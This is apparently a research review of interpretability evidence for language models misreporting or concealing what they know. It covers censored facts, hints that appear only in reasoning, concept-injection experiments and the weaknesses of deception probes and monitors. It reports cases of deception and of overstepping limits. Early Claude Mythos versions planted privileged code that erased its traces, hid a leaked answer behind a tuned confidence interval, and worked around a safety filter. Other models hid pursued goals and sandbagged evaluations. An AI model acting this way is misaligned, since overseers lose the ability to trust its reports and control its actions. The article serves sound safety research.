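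The models could also identify many of their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was false, both Qwen3 models did nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Asking directly whether the last answer contained inaccuracies was less reliable, and the smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An investigator should therefore ask a model to judge its answer as if someone else had written it, rather than rely on it to report its own inaccuracies.

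These results provide stronger evidence of misreporting than the sycophancy experiments do. The model states something false, gives the correct facts under other conditions, and can identify the false statement when it seems to come from elsewhere. The results are also good evidence of concealment, since the developers trained the models to treat certain subjects differently. But Casademunt and colleagues didn't trace the facts through the layers, so we don't know whether the last layers suppress them or the model uses a different computation from the start.

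Language also affects this behaviour. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that four Chinese models deflected in 23 percent of their Chinese-language answers to political requests, for example by sending people to official channels, but in only 2 percent of their English ones. The models may be adapting to a domestic audience, or they may have learned different conventions from Chinese and English text. A deflection isn't necessarily a misreport, since the user may well see that the model has avoided the question.

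### When the prompt forbids a word

Finding a withheld fact in a model's activations doesn't by itself show that the model is concealing it, since the fact can also be found there when a user has openly asked the model not to mention it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe scenes such as an arctic environment. Some prompts added "Do not mention white bear", some told the model to include one, and some didn't refer to it. They analysed only the replies that obeyed the ban, then used probes to look for the forbidden concept.

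At the last layer, the average probe score was 0.85 for prompts that banned the concept, 0.87 for prompts that required it, and 0.26 for prompts that didn't mention it. These scores came from token positions associated with the concept, and a prompt that bans "white bear" contains those words, so it is unsurprising that the probe finds them.

Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore also tried bans that described the concept without naming it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The score was still 0.67, compared with 0.14 when the prompt didn't refer to the concept. The result also held in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The probe therefore wasn't merely detecting the banned word, although a description still gives the model plenty of clues.

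The score depended heavily on the position at which the activations were read. At the prompt's last token, a direct ban raised the score most at layer 3 (0.67 compared with 0.39), and the effect faded in later layers. So a concept can remain readable across the prompt while becoming less readable at the position where the model begins its answer. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't change the activations to test whether the model used the concept to obey the ban, so the concept's presence may have been left over from processing the prompt.

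Openly banning a concept is a useful control for a suspected case of concealment. If the concept is just as readable in the activations when the user has banned it, its presence there doesn't distinguish concealment from obedience. The secret-word model is stronger evidence of concealment because "gold" isn't in the prompt and the model relies on the word to choose hints.

### Hints that appear only in the reasoning

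Reasoning models write out their thinking before answering, so a researcher can sometimes see that a model abandoned the right answer without having to read its activations. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly stolen answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

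Young searched the thinking and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4 percent of the cases, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, in both in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. The thinking-only rate ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

In its written thinking on one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the supplied answer key listed C, and chose C. Its final answer was just "C". This is about as clear as an override gets, because the model wrote down both the right answer and its reason for giving another. Still, the written thinking is also text the model generated, so it doesn't directly show the computation.

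The bare "C" is less clearly a misreport. The prompt had supplied the answer key, so the model may have been giving the answer it thought the key required. The user already knew about the hint. A one-letter answer contains no claim about how the model chose it, and Young found that most omissions in the models with the highest rates were of this kind. Keyword searches exaggerate the contrast further, because thousands of words of reasoning are far more likely to include "source" or "pattern" than a single letter is.

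If models were leaving out hints because they were embarrassing or improper, the omissions should depend on the kind of hint. They did vary:

| Kind of hint | Mentioned only in the thinking (percent) |
|---|---|
| Consistency with earlier answers | 72.2 |
| Improperly obtained information | 62.7 |
| Information about the grader | 56.2 |
| Metadata | 55.4 |
| Visual pattern | 40.9 |
| A professor's opinion | 38.7 |

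The rate was high for improper hints, but it was higher for consistency with earlier answers, which there is little reason to hide. The keywords also differed between the hints, so the table is weak evidence that models deliberately hide improper influences.

Some individual answers are harder to excuse. Young read more than 60 cases closely. In one, GPT-OSS-120B planned in its thinking not to state that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". In another, DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint to a false answer about diabetes and urinary catheters, although its thinking had supported a different option. Its final answer gave a new medical argument for the hinted option, as if that were the reason for its choice.

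That answer misreports both the fact and the reason for choosing it. DeepSeek-R1 also had the second-lowest rate among the 12 models of mentioning the hint only in its thinking, at 23.7 percent. A model that usually mentions the hint can still invent a justification, so an investigator needs to compare the reasons in the answer with those in the thinking, not just search both for the same words.

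## A disputed case: reports of injected concepts that fade in the last layers

DeepSeek-R1's written thinking clearly showed that it had favoured a different answer. The Qwen model that denied having a planted concept wrote no such thinking, so the evidence that it held another answer comes mostly from the logit lens. Nobody has identified the components that make "yes" less likely in its last layers, and the best evidence about possible causes comes from other models, which researchers tested in different ways.

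### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced concept injection to test whether models can report on their own internal states. A model can write a convincing description of its inner workings just by imitating its training text, but injection gives the researcher a known internal state to check the description against.

Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations on the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

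At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. Anthropic's released models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, Opus received the vector for "ocean" and replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey suggests that a habit of refusing may sometimes mask detection. But the vector could also have made ocean words more likely without the model detecting a change.

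In Lindsey's experiment the vector stayed in place while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a stricter procedure. They added the vector at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct only while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, and removed it before asking the question. The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from activations the model had stored from the opening exchange.

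They measured the probability of "yes" right after "The answer is". In some prompts they included a document that explained how a model can access its earlier internal states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The margins below are calculated from the average probabilities, assuming that "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability.

| Prompt | "Yes", no injection | "Yes", injection | Margin, no injection | Margin, injection |
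|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | −6.2 | −5.8 |
| Document | 0.8% | 39.9% | −4.8 | −0.4 |

The document raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent and false positives by only 0.6 points. It raised the margin by 5.4 with an injection and by 1.4 without one. If it had only corrected a misplaced cutoff, the two increases would have been about the same. These margin figures are rough, because a few concepts with very high probabilities can dominate an average, but a fixed offset doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

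The document also changed what the lens could read inside the model. In a separate task, the model had to pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the document raised the information the lens reading at layer 62 gave about the right choice from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17. Concealment requires the internal answer to stay the same, so comparing prompts with and without the document can't establish it.

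The document also does not reliably make a model report what it has detected. When the question asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", Qwen's accuracy was 68 percent with no document and 84 percent with meaningless filler text, where 50 percent is chance. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the document instead lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. With the document, Llama said "yes" in 97 percent of trials without an injection and, as the accuracy figure implies, in about 73 percent of trials with one. Its output therefore still reflected the injection, but in reverse. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reached 88.6 percent accuracy with the document. All three models showed a drop in the last layers.

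### A general push towards "yes"

To check whether an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the same concepts before unrelated questions. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 points on factual questions with clear answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. It changed by up to 8.0 points on ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the injection question was 39.1 points, but with some documents the probability changed more on the confusing questions than on the injection question.

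The small percentage shifts on the clear questions do not rule out a strong general push toward "yes." If "yes" starts at 0.001 percent, raising its margin by 4.4, as the injection did when the document was present, brings it only to about 0.08 percent. Researchers should therefore compare the margins.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared how injections changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to a detection question and to factual questions whose answer was "no". At one setting, the injection raised the margin for "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual questions. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 settings (a correlation of 0.999), so the model's apparent detection was entirely a general shift toward "yes". Yet the same model could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection with up to 88 percent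 accuracy. A yes-or-no question can thus give false evidence of detection and also miss information that the model can use in another task.

A general push towards "yes" is a less likely explanation for Qwen. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, "yes" rose by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concepts. Larger models provide better evidence. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) applied the logit lens to trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell in the late layers. On ordinary questions whose answer was "no", injection lowered the ratio, which makes a general lens error or a push towards "yes" less likely.

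But an injection may push the model toward "yes" only on questions that resemble the injection question. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3 whether another model had received an injection. When they injected at certain layers, Qwen3 said "yes" as often as it did when asked about itself. Even at a setting where it distinguished the two cases better, it claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands.

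### What the internal "yes" could mean

If Qwen's internal "yes" is a real signal, it could mean that the activations contain an injected concept, or only that something about the earlier text is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that used the wording of the prompt, instead of injection, to push a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't run this test on the signal in Qwen.

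Lederman and Mahowald likewise found that models could detect an injection without knowing what it was. "Apple" made up 74.8 percent of Qwen3's wrong guesses, whatever the injected concept. The smaller Qwen's activations contained information about particular concepts, but unevenly. With the document, the layer-62 reading favoured "programming" almost every time it was the right answer, but almost never favoured "cats" when that was right. Some of this information may be left over from the injected vector, and the model need not represent that the vector was injected.

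This kind of trace can exist without any training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints. Early in pretraining, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. Before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent for shuffled labels. An untrained network has no answer to conceal, so a readable trace is not enough to show that a model has an answer to conceal.

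The lens reading in Qwen is stronger evidence than such a probe, because the model's own output matrix decodes the signal as the word "yes". But it doesn't show that the model uses the signal for anything else. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found one weak sign of a wider effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model gave the same answer whether or not its activations had been altered, but its confidence in that answer separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.647.

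### What could lower "yes" in the last layers

Entropy neurons alone can't turn a leading "yes" into "no", because scaling all the logits equally preserves their ranking. If "yes" leads by 4 at layer 60 and trails by 5.8 at the output, either some other component lowered the margin or the lens overstated the lead.

Entropy neurons could still explain why information about which of the nine concepts was injected also drops in the final layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues left out the "no injection" option when they calculated this information, so a preference for denying injections can't directly explain the drop. But they calculated it from probabilities, and flattening those would reduce the information even if the right concept remained the most probable. A general loss of confidence may therefore occur alongside a more specific drop in "yes".

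Copy suppression could also explain the fading. The prompt tells the model to begin with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", so both words are already in the text. An attention head like L10H7 in GPT-2 Small would lower the score of "yes" when the model strongly predicted it. But it would have to act selectively, because the model still answered "yes" almost every time when asked whether the Earth is a planet. "Yes" may have a larger lead over "no" on that question, so a fair test would compare questions on which "yes" leads by similar margins at layer 60.

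The researchers' count of "yes" also needs checking. It included the Chinese character 是, which can mean "yes" or "is", and the model had just read "The answer is". In the middle layers, some of what was counted as "yes" could be a translation of "is". This wouldn't by itself explain why the reading is higher after an injection, but separate curves for each token would show how much 是 contributes to the total.

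Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the drop, none of which they tested. Post-training may penalize claims to unusual abilities. Such claims may be rare in the pretraining text, which would make them unlikely continuations. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default.

### Gates and evidence carriers in Gemma

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how a model comes to deny an injection. They studied Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. Like Lindsey, they kept the injected vector in place while the model answered. Another language model judged whether each reply claimed to detect an injection.

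They analysed Gemma's MLPs with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP using a large set of features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Among the features that most strongly favoured "No" over "Yes", they found some they call gates. The most important gate, in layer 45, normally responds to text just before an emphatic "no". It is most active when no concept is injected, so "No" is the default answer.

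An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and changes of topic. Together they reduce the gates' activity, which allows the model to report the injection. When the researchers removed the evidence carriers' response to the injection, the main gate's activity roughly doubled.

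Resetting the gates themselves to the values they have without an injection turned them back up, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the low gate values from injected runs into runs without an injection made the model claim to detect an injection in up to 25.1 percent of cases. The gates therefore help determine the answer. However, the transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the features may not match the model's computation exactly.

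The main gate responded much less clearly to injections in Gemma's base model, which had not yet had assistant training. That model reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues then tested successive training stages of OLMo-3.1-32B. False reports fell to about zero only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In their own training runs, pairs about code or mathematics alone were enough to make the model report an injection more often when there had been one than when there hadn't. So this ability doesn't seem to require training on what an AI may say about itself. Answering "no" by default may even help make it possible, because random "yes" answers give no information about whether there was an injection.

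Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call this mechanism a "plausible counterpart" to the drop in Qwen, but they haven't looked for gates there. The depths match only loosely, since Gemma's main gate is almost three-quarters of the way through the network, while Qwen's "yes" peaks more than nine-tenths of the way through and falls only in the last two or three layers. Gemma also has gates in later layers, which would be better candidates for a counterpart.

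### Removing the refusal direction

Macar and colleagues also removed Gemma's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent, at a lower injection strength than in the gate experiments. The share of trials in which Gemma both reported the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. Removing refusal directions also helped in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while removing a random direction usually didn't.

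The gates kept working after this change, so they aren't just the refusal direction. Refusal seems to further suppress reports of an injection. In a follow-up, Macar and colleagues trained five models to prefer replies that claimed some functional counterpart to human inner states over replies that denied having one. Detection improved in all five, with false positives near zero. Training the models to prefer tentative wording made no difference. This suggests that models learn to deny having internal states, which supports Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' first explanation, though the follow-up used other models and kept the vector active.

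### When is "no" the better default?

The figures for Gemma make it possible to calculate when this reluctance helps. Let q be the share of cases with an injection:

correct with the refusal direction = 0.108q + 1.000(1 − q)

correct without it = 0.638q + 0.927(1 − q)

Gemma's yes-or-no answers are equally accurate with and without the refusal direction when 0.073 = 0.603q, where q is the share of cases that involve an injection. The refusal direction therefore makes the answers more accurate only if q is below about 12 percent.

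| Share of cases with an injection | Correct with the refusal direction | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 92% |
| 12% | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 55% | 78% |

The reluctance is sensible in ordinary use, where almost nobody injects concepts into a model, but it loses correct answers in an experiment where half of the trials have injections. The same trade-off applies to a gate that favours "No", but the 12 percent threshold comes from removing the refusal direction, so the threshold for a gate would have to be calculated separately. The calculation also treats false alarms and misses as equally bad, and a safety team might well accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

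Both research teams told their models that half of the trials would have injections. A model with no other evidence should therefore give "yes" a probability of 50 percent, which yields an average log loss of 0.69. Qwen's averages without the document imply a loss of at least 2.9. Its output was badly calibrated to the rate in the prompt, so the late drop probably didn't usefully correct its confidence in this experiment.

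The prompt asked whether the model *detected* an injected thought, so "no" could be a true answer even after an injection if Qwen carried a trace of it but nothing in the model registered the trace as an injection. The prompt also stated that a concept had been injected, which conflicts with the 50 percent rate. A better test would ask whether an injection took place, remove the conflicting statement, and vary both the stated rate and the real one. Raising the rate from 1 to 50 percent should raise a calibrated model's margin for "yes" by about 4.6 on every trial. Macar and colleagues tried a prompt that gave a rate of 20 percent, but it also told the model to be conservative, so it can't isolate the effect of the rate.

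### The verdicts that remain open

Of the five verdicts, only open suppression can be set aside, because even if Qwen held the answer "yes", it said "no" rather than openly declining to answer. The model may have a trace of something unusual but not know whether a concept was injected. A misplaced cutoff may explain part of the failure, and the AUC of the output margin over individual trials would show how much. The late layers may apply a caution that suits ordinary use, or the model may misreport. There is no evidence yet of concealment, because nobody has tested whether the drop depends on who is asking or what would follow from a "yes".

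Deciding between these possibilities requires changing the components behind the drop. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did something similar in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had to say which of ten positions had received an injection, or answer "none". The researchers scored the first output token, so they needed neither a yes-or-no question nor a language model as judge. They found sets of 32 middle-layer attention heads that influenced whether the model reported any position. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection made "none" more common, even when other heads still supplied the location.

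For Qwen, a researcher would first measure which heads and MLPs lower the margin for "yes" in the last three layers. In injected runs, they would then replace the outputs of these components with their average outputs on unrelated questions where "yes" had a similar lead at layer 60. They should also make the same replacement in runs without an injection and in runs where only the wording of the prompt pushes the model towards the concept.

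If "yes" rises in all of these runs, the components impose a general default, and their log loss at realistic injection rates will show whether that default is useful. If "yes" rises after both injections and suggestive wording, but not in plain runs, the model was probably detecting something unusual rather than an injection specifically. If it rises only after real injections, the components were suppressing a correct answer. To call the original "no" a misreport, the researcher would also have to show that the model uses the same signal in another task, such as deciding whether to discard an answer that the injection had corrupted. The researcher could then test for concealment by changing the stated audience or the consequences of a "yes".

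## What this means for deception detectors

Tracing the components behind a single answer takes too much work to repeat for every reply. A deception probe could monitor a model in everyday use because it scores each reply from activations the model has already computed. But a probe learns whatever best separates its two sets of training examples, and deceit is rarely the only difference between them.

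### Training a probe to detect deceit

Much recent work starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), training it takes four steps:

1. Write a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", into the model's reply.
2. Place it once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
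3. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell from these activations which instruction the model received.

Without the last five tokens, the probe has no access to how the statement ends, and therefore to whether it is true. The instruction is then the only difference between the two sets. The hope is that a model represents an intention to deceive in much the same way whether or not it was told to deceive.

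The first results supported this. The probe had an AUC above 0.96 on tests that included a model hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. But it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later researchers found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and got much worse results. Its AUC was 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on known facts from the MASK benchmark, where it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant playing down information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

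### Obedience, role-play and falsehood

The training method may be one reason for the Boeing error. A true statement is consistent with the instruction to be honest but violates the instruction to deceive, so the probe may learn to associate disobedience with deceit.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this and similar confusions. They collected 8,916 replies from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. However, they could have done so just by recognizing the prompt, because only the false answers followed a character description. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the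 same description.

They also built three tests in which something other than truth pointed to the false answer:

- In the likelihood test, worked examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer the more probable continuation.
- In the belief test, the prompt gave the model a character who privately believed something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the obedience test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule and the wrong one, "[11]", followed it.

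The table shows the AUC for ranking true answers as more honest than false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
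| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row shows the 2025 instruction-pair probe. Its performance fell from good to slightly worse than chance when both answers were given the same prompt. On the obedience test, this probe and the next four usually scored the wrong but obedient answer as more honest.

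The last row shows results for a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained themselves. Its extra training examples included instructions to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly, so the model had to disobey to tell the truth. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data to remove these confusions. The score of 0.976 is better evidence, because the training data contained none of the characters.

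Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character, so even this probe doesn't detect deceit as such. They chose this definition because false content can harm a user whatever the model's reason for producing it. By that definition, a correct detector flags a flat-earther's speech that the user requested, although such a speech isn't misreporting in the sense used here. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers had the same character prompt.

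### One detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find a better general one, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and each of the other three factors accounted for at most 3 percent. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0 percent. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and on Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31.

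They conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But a probe that detected obedience would also depend heavily on the instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the probes detect intention or obedience.

Across ten test sets, the original instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set from those aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, raised the average to 0.797. That figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe using its results on the same test set. When they chose the best probe on half of the data, it also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, against 6 percent by chance. Matching a probe to the expected kind of deception seems to help, but an auditor has to know what kind to expect.

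Probes trained on part of a test set did far better on the rest of it, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations clearly differ between honest and deceptive replies in each set, but the difference a probe learns from one set often doesn't carry over to another.

High accuracy within a single dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the arguments apart. Accuracy was near chance for the smallest models, 70 to 80 percent for ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters, and over 90 percent for the best reasoning model. The labels came from the exam's answer key, so a model that was merely mistaken could be labeled deceptive. The probes may also have detected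 weak arguments or the instruction to defend a wrong option. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not produce true deception.

### Probes compared with text monitors

A company could also have a second language model check the text for signs of deceit. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared this approach with probes trained on a much larger dataset of 163,016 conversations. They targeted only "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false. In nearly all the training examples, the conversation itself established the truth, for instance through a tool result that the reply contradicted.

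Many of the conversations ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The dataset included honest and dishonest replies to this question after both honest and dishonest first answers, so a probe couldn't learn that "yes" is honest.

The main tests used AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to complete a hidden second one. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They inserted "Yes" and "No" as replies and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

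| Test | Probe AUC | Comparison AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, agents with hidden tasks | 0.987 | 0.977 (best text monitor) |
| BashArena, agents with hidden tasks | 0.980 | 0.976 (best text monitor) |
| Denials of a hidden goal, median of eight models | 0.908 | 0.913 (the model's own output) |

The probes' small AUC leads over the text monitors can mean larger differences in detection at a strict threshold. If the scores formed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.987 would catch 79 percent of bad steps at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and one with 0.977 would catch 69 percent. On one large Qwen agent, the best probe's detection rate was actually 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on the Kimi K3 model. Running a probe also costs far less than having a large model read every step.

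The probes had an advantage, however, because the agent's activations could reflect its written reasoning and its system prompt, and the text monitors saw neither. If the system prompt contained the instruction for the hidden task, the probe could have detected that the agent was following it. An agent that came up with its own plan would have no such instruction. But the probe must have detected more than the instruction's presence, because steps from the same runs before the hidden task began counted as innocent. The commercial models the researchers tried as monitors, including Claude Opus 5.5, refused too many requests for a fair comparison.

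The third row covers falsehoods that no monitor could identify from the transcript. Each of eight models had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be true from one model and false from another. The probe did well on most of the models, but so did a version of the output margin, the logit of a reply admitting the lie minus the logit of one denying it. As with the logic questions, the output logits already contained much of what the probe detected.

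One of these models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and behaved normally with users on the free tier. When business customers asked about the goal, a detector with its threshold set to wrongly flag 2 percent of honest denials caught 94 percent of the false ones. With free users, the same approach caught 2 percent. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is in its free-tier role. If so, its denial to free users isn't concealment, since its internal answer changes with the audience. But an auditor who tested only the free version would learn almost nothing about the danger to business customers.

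The probes also had an AUC of at least 0.98 on politically censored questions in all but the smallest model. This may overstate how well they would do in practice, because the researchers used only answers that a judge rated as clearly false or clearly truthful.

### When deception is rare

Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments. Suppose a company monitors a million replies, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive, and uses a probe that catches 94 percent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest ones. It catches 94 of the 100 deceptive replies but also flags 19,998 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only one alarm in about 214 is real. In general:

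share of alarms that are real = recall × rate / (recall × rate + false-positive rate × (1 − rate))

Here recall is the share of deceptive replies the detector catches, and the rate is the share of all replies that are deceptive.

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94 | 19,998 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 94 | 100 | 48% |

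The lower rows are optimistic because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also makes a detector miss more real cases. Such low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. At 0.01 percent, a researcher would need 100,000 honest replies to expect even ten false alarms.

A second detector can filter out false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the 2 percent probe, checked every alarm from that probe, and made unrelated mistakes, about 88 real and 400 false alarms would remain, so 18 percent would be real. But the two detectors' mistakes are likely to overlap, since a spy story that sets off a false alarm in one probe may do the same in another.

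### How Anthropic uses internal evidence

Anthropic has applied this kind of two-stage screening to its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to release generally, describes a search for signs of misconduct during training. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and picked out features (directions) related to concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It then flagged transcripts where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 percent of a comparison set.

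A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had an uninteresting cause, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. This second stage matters because false alarms add up across features. With 20 unrelated features, each set to flag 1 percent of ordinary transcripts, about 18 percent of those transcripts would trigger at least one.

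Anthropic also examined two cases in which early versions of the model covered up what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code in a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and wrote that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while it did this.

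In the other case, the model was told not to read the database records that contained the answer to its problem, but an overly broad search accidentally returned it. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened its confidence interval so that it would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active during the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model chose the interval. The motive was already clear from the model's written reasoning, so here the features mostly confirmed it.

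A third case shows why an active feature isn't enough to establish concealment. After a safety filter blocked the model from putting a risky permission flag in a script, the model left the flag out but added a comment telling the user to supply it when running the script. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, although the comment openly described the workaround. Anthropic also used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, and its descriptions suggested that the first model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the circumvention of a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The second model can invent details, so its descriptions aren't conclusive either.

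An active "concealment" feature shows that the model is representing something related to concealment. The model may be hiding something, writing about someone who is, or openly getting around a restriction. A reviewer still has to establish what the model knew, what it told the user and whether the feature affected its behaviour.

In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. However, the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often obeyed system prompts to assert things it knew were false.

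The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter test than whether a feature is active. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires internal readings that connect a state to a concrete choice by the model. By this standard, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card includes little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The scores are also judgements that a state and a choice are connected, and only an intervention could show that the state caused the choice.

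### Designing a detector

The deception-probe studies described here didn't examine entropy neurons, so much of what final-layer research implies for detectors is inference. The advice to read several layers has the most direct support. Boxo and colleagues found that accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly, and Dingeto's recognition test for hidden answers also worked best in the middle. Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers, from 30 to 90 percent of the model's depth. A single well-chosen layer can be enough, as it was for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe, but reading several also shows where a signal fades, which a last-layer detector can't show.

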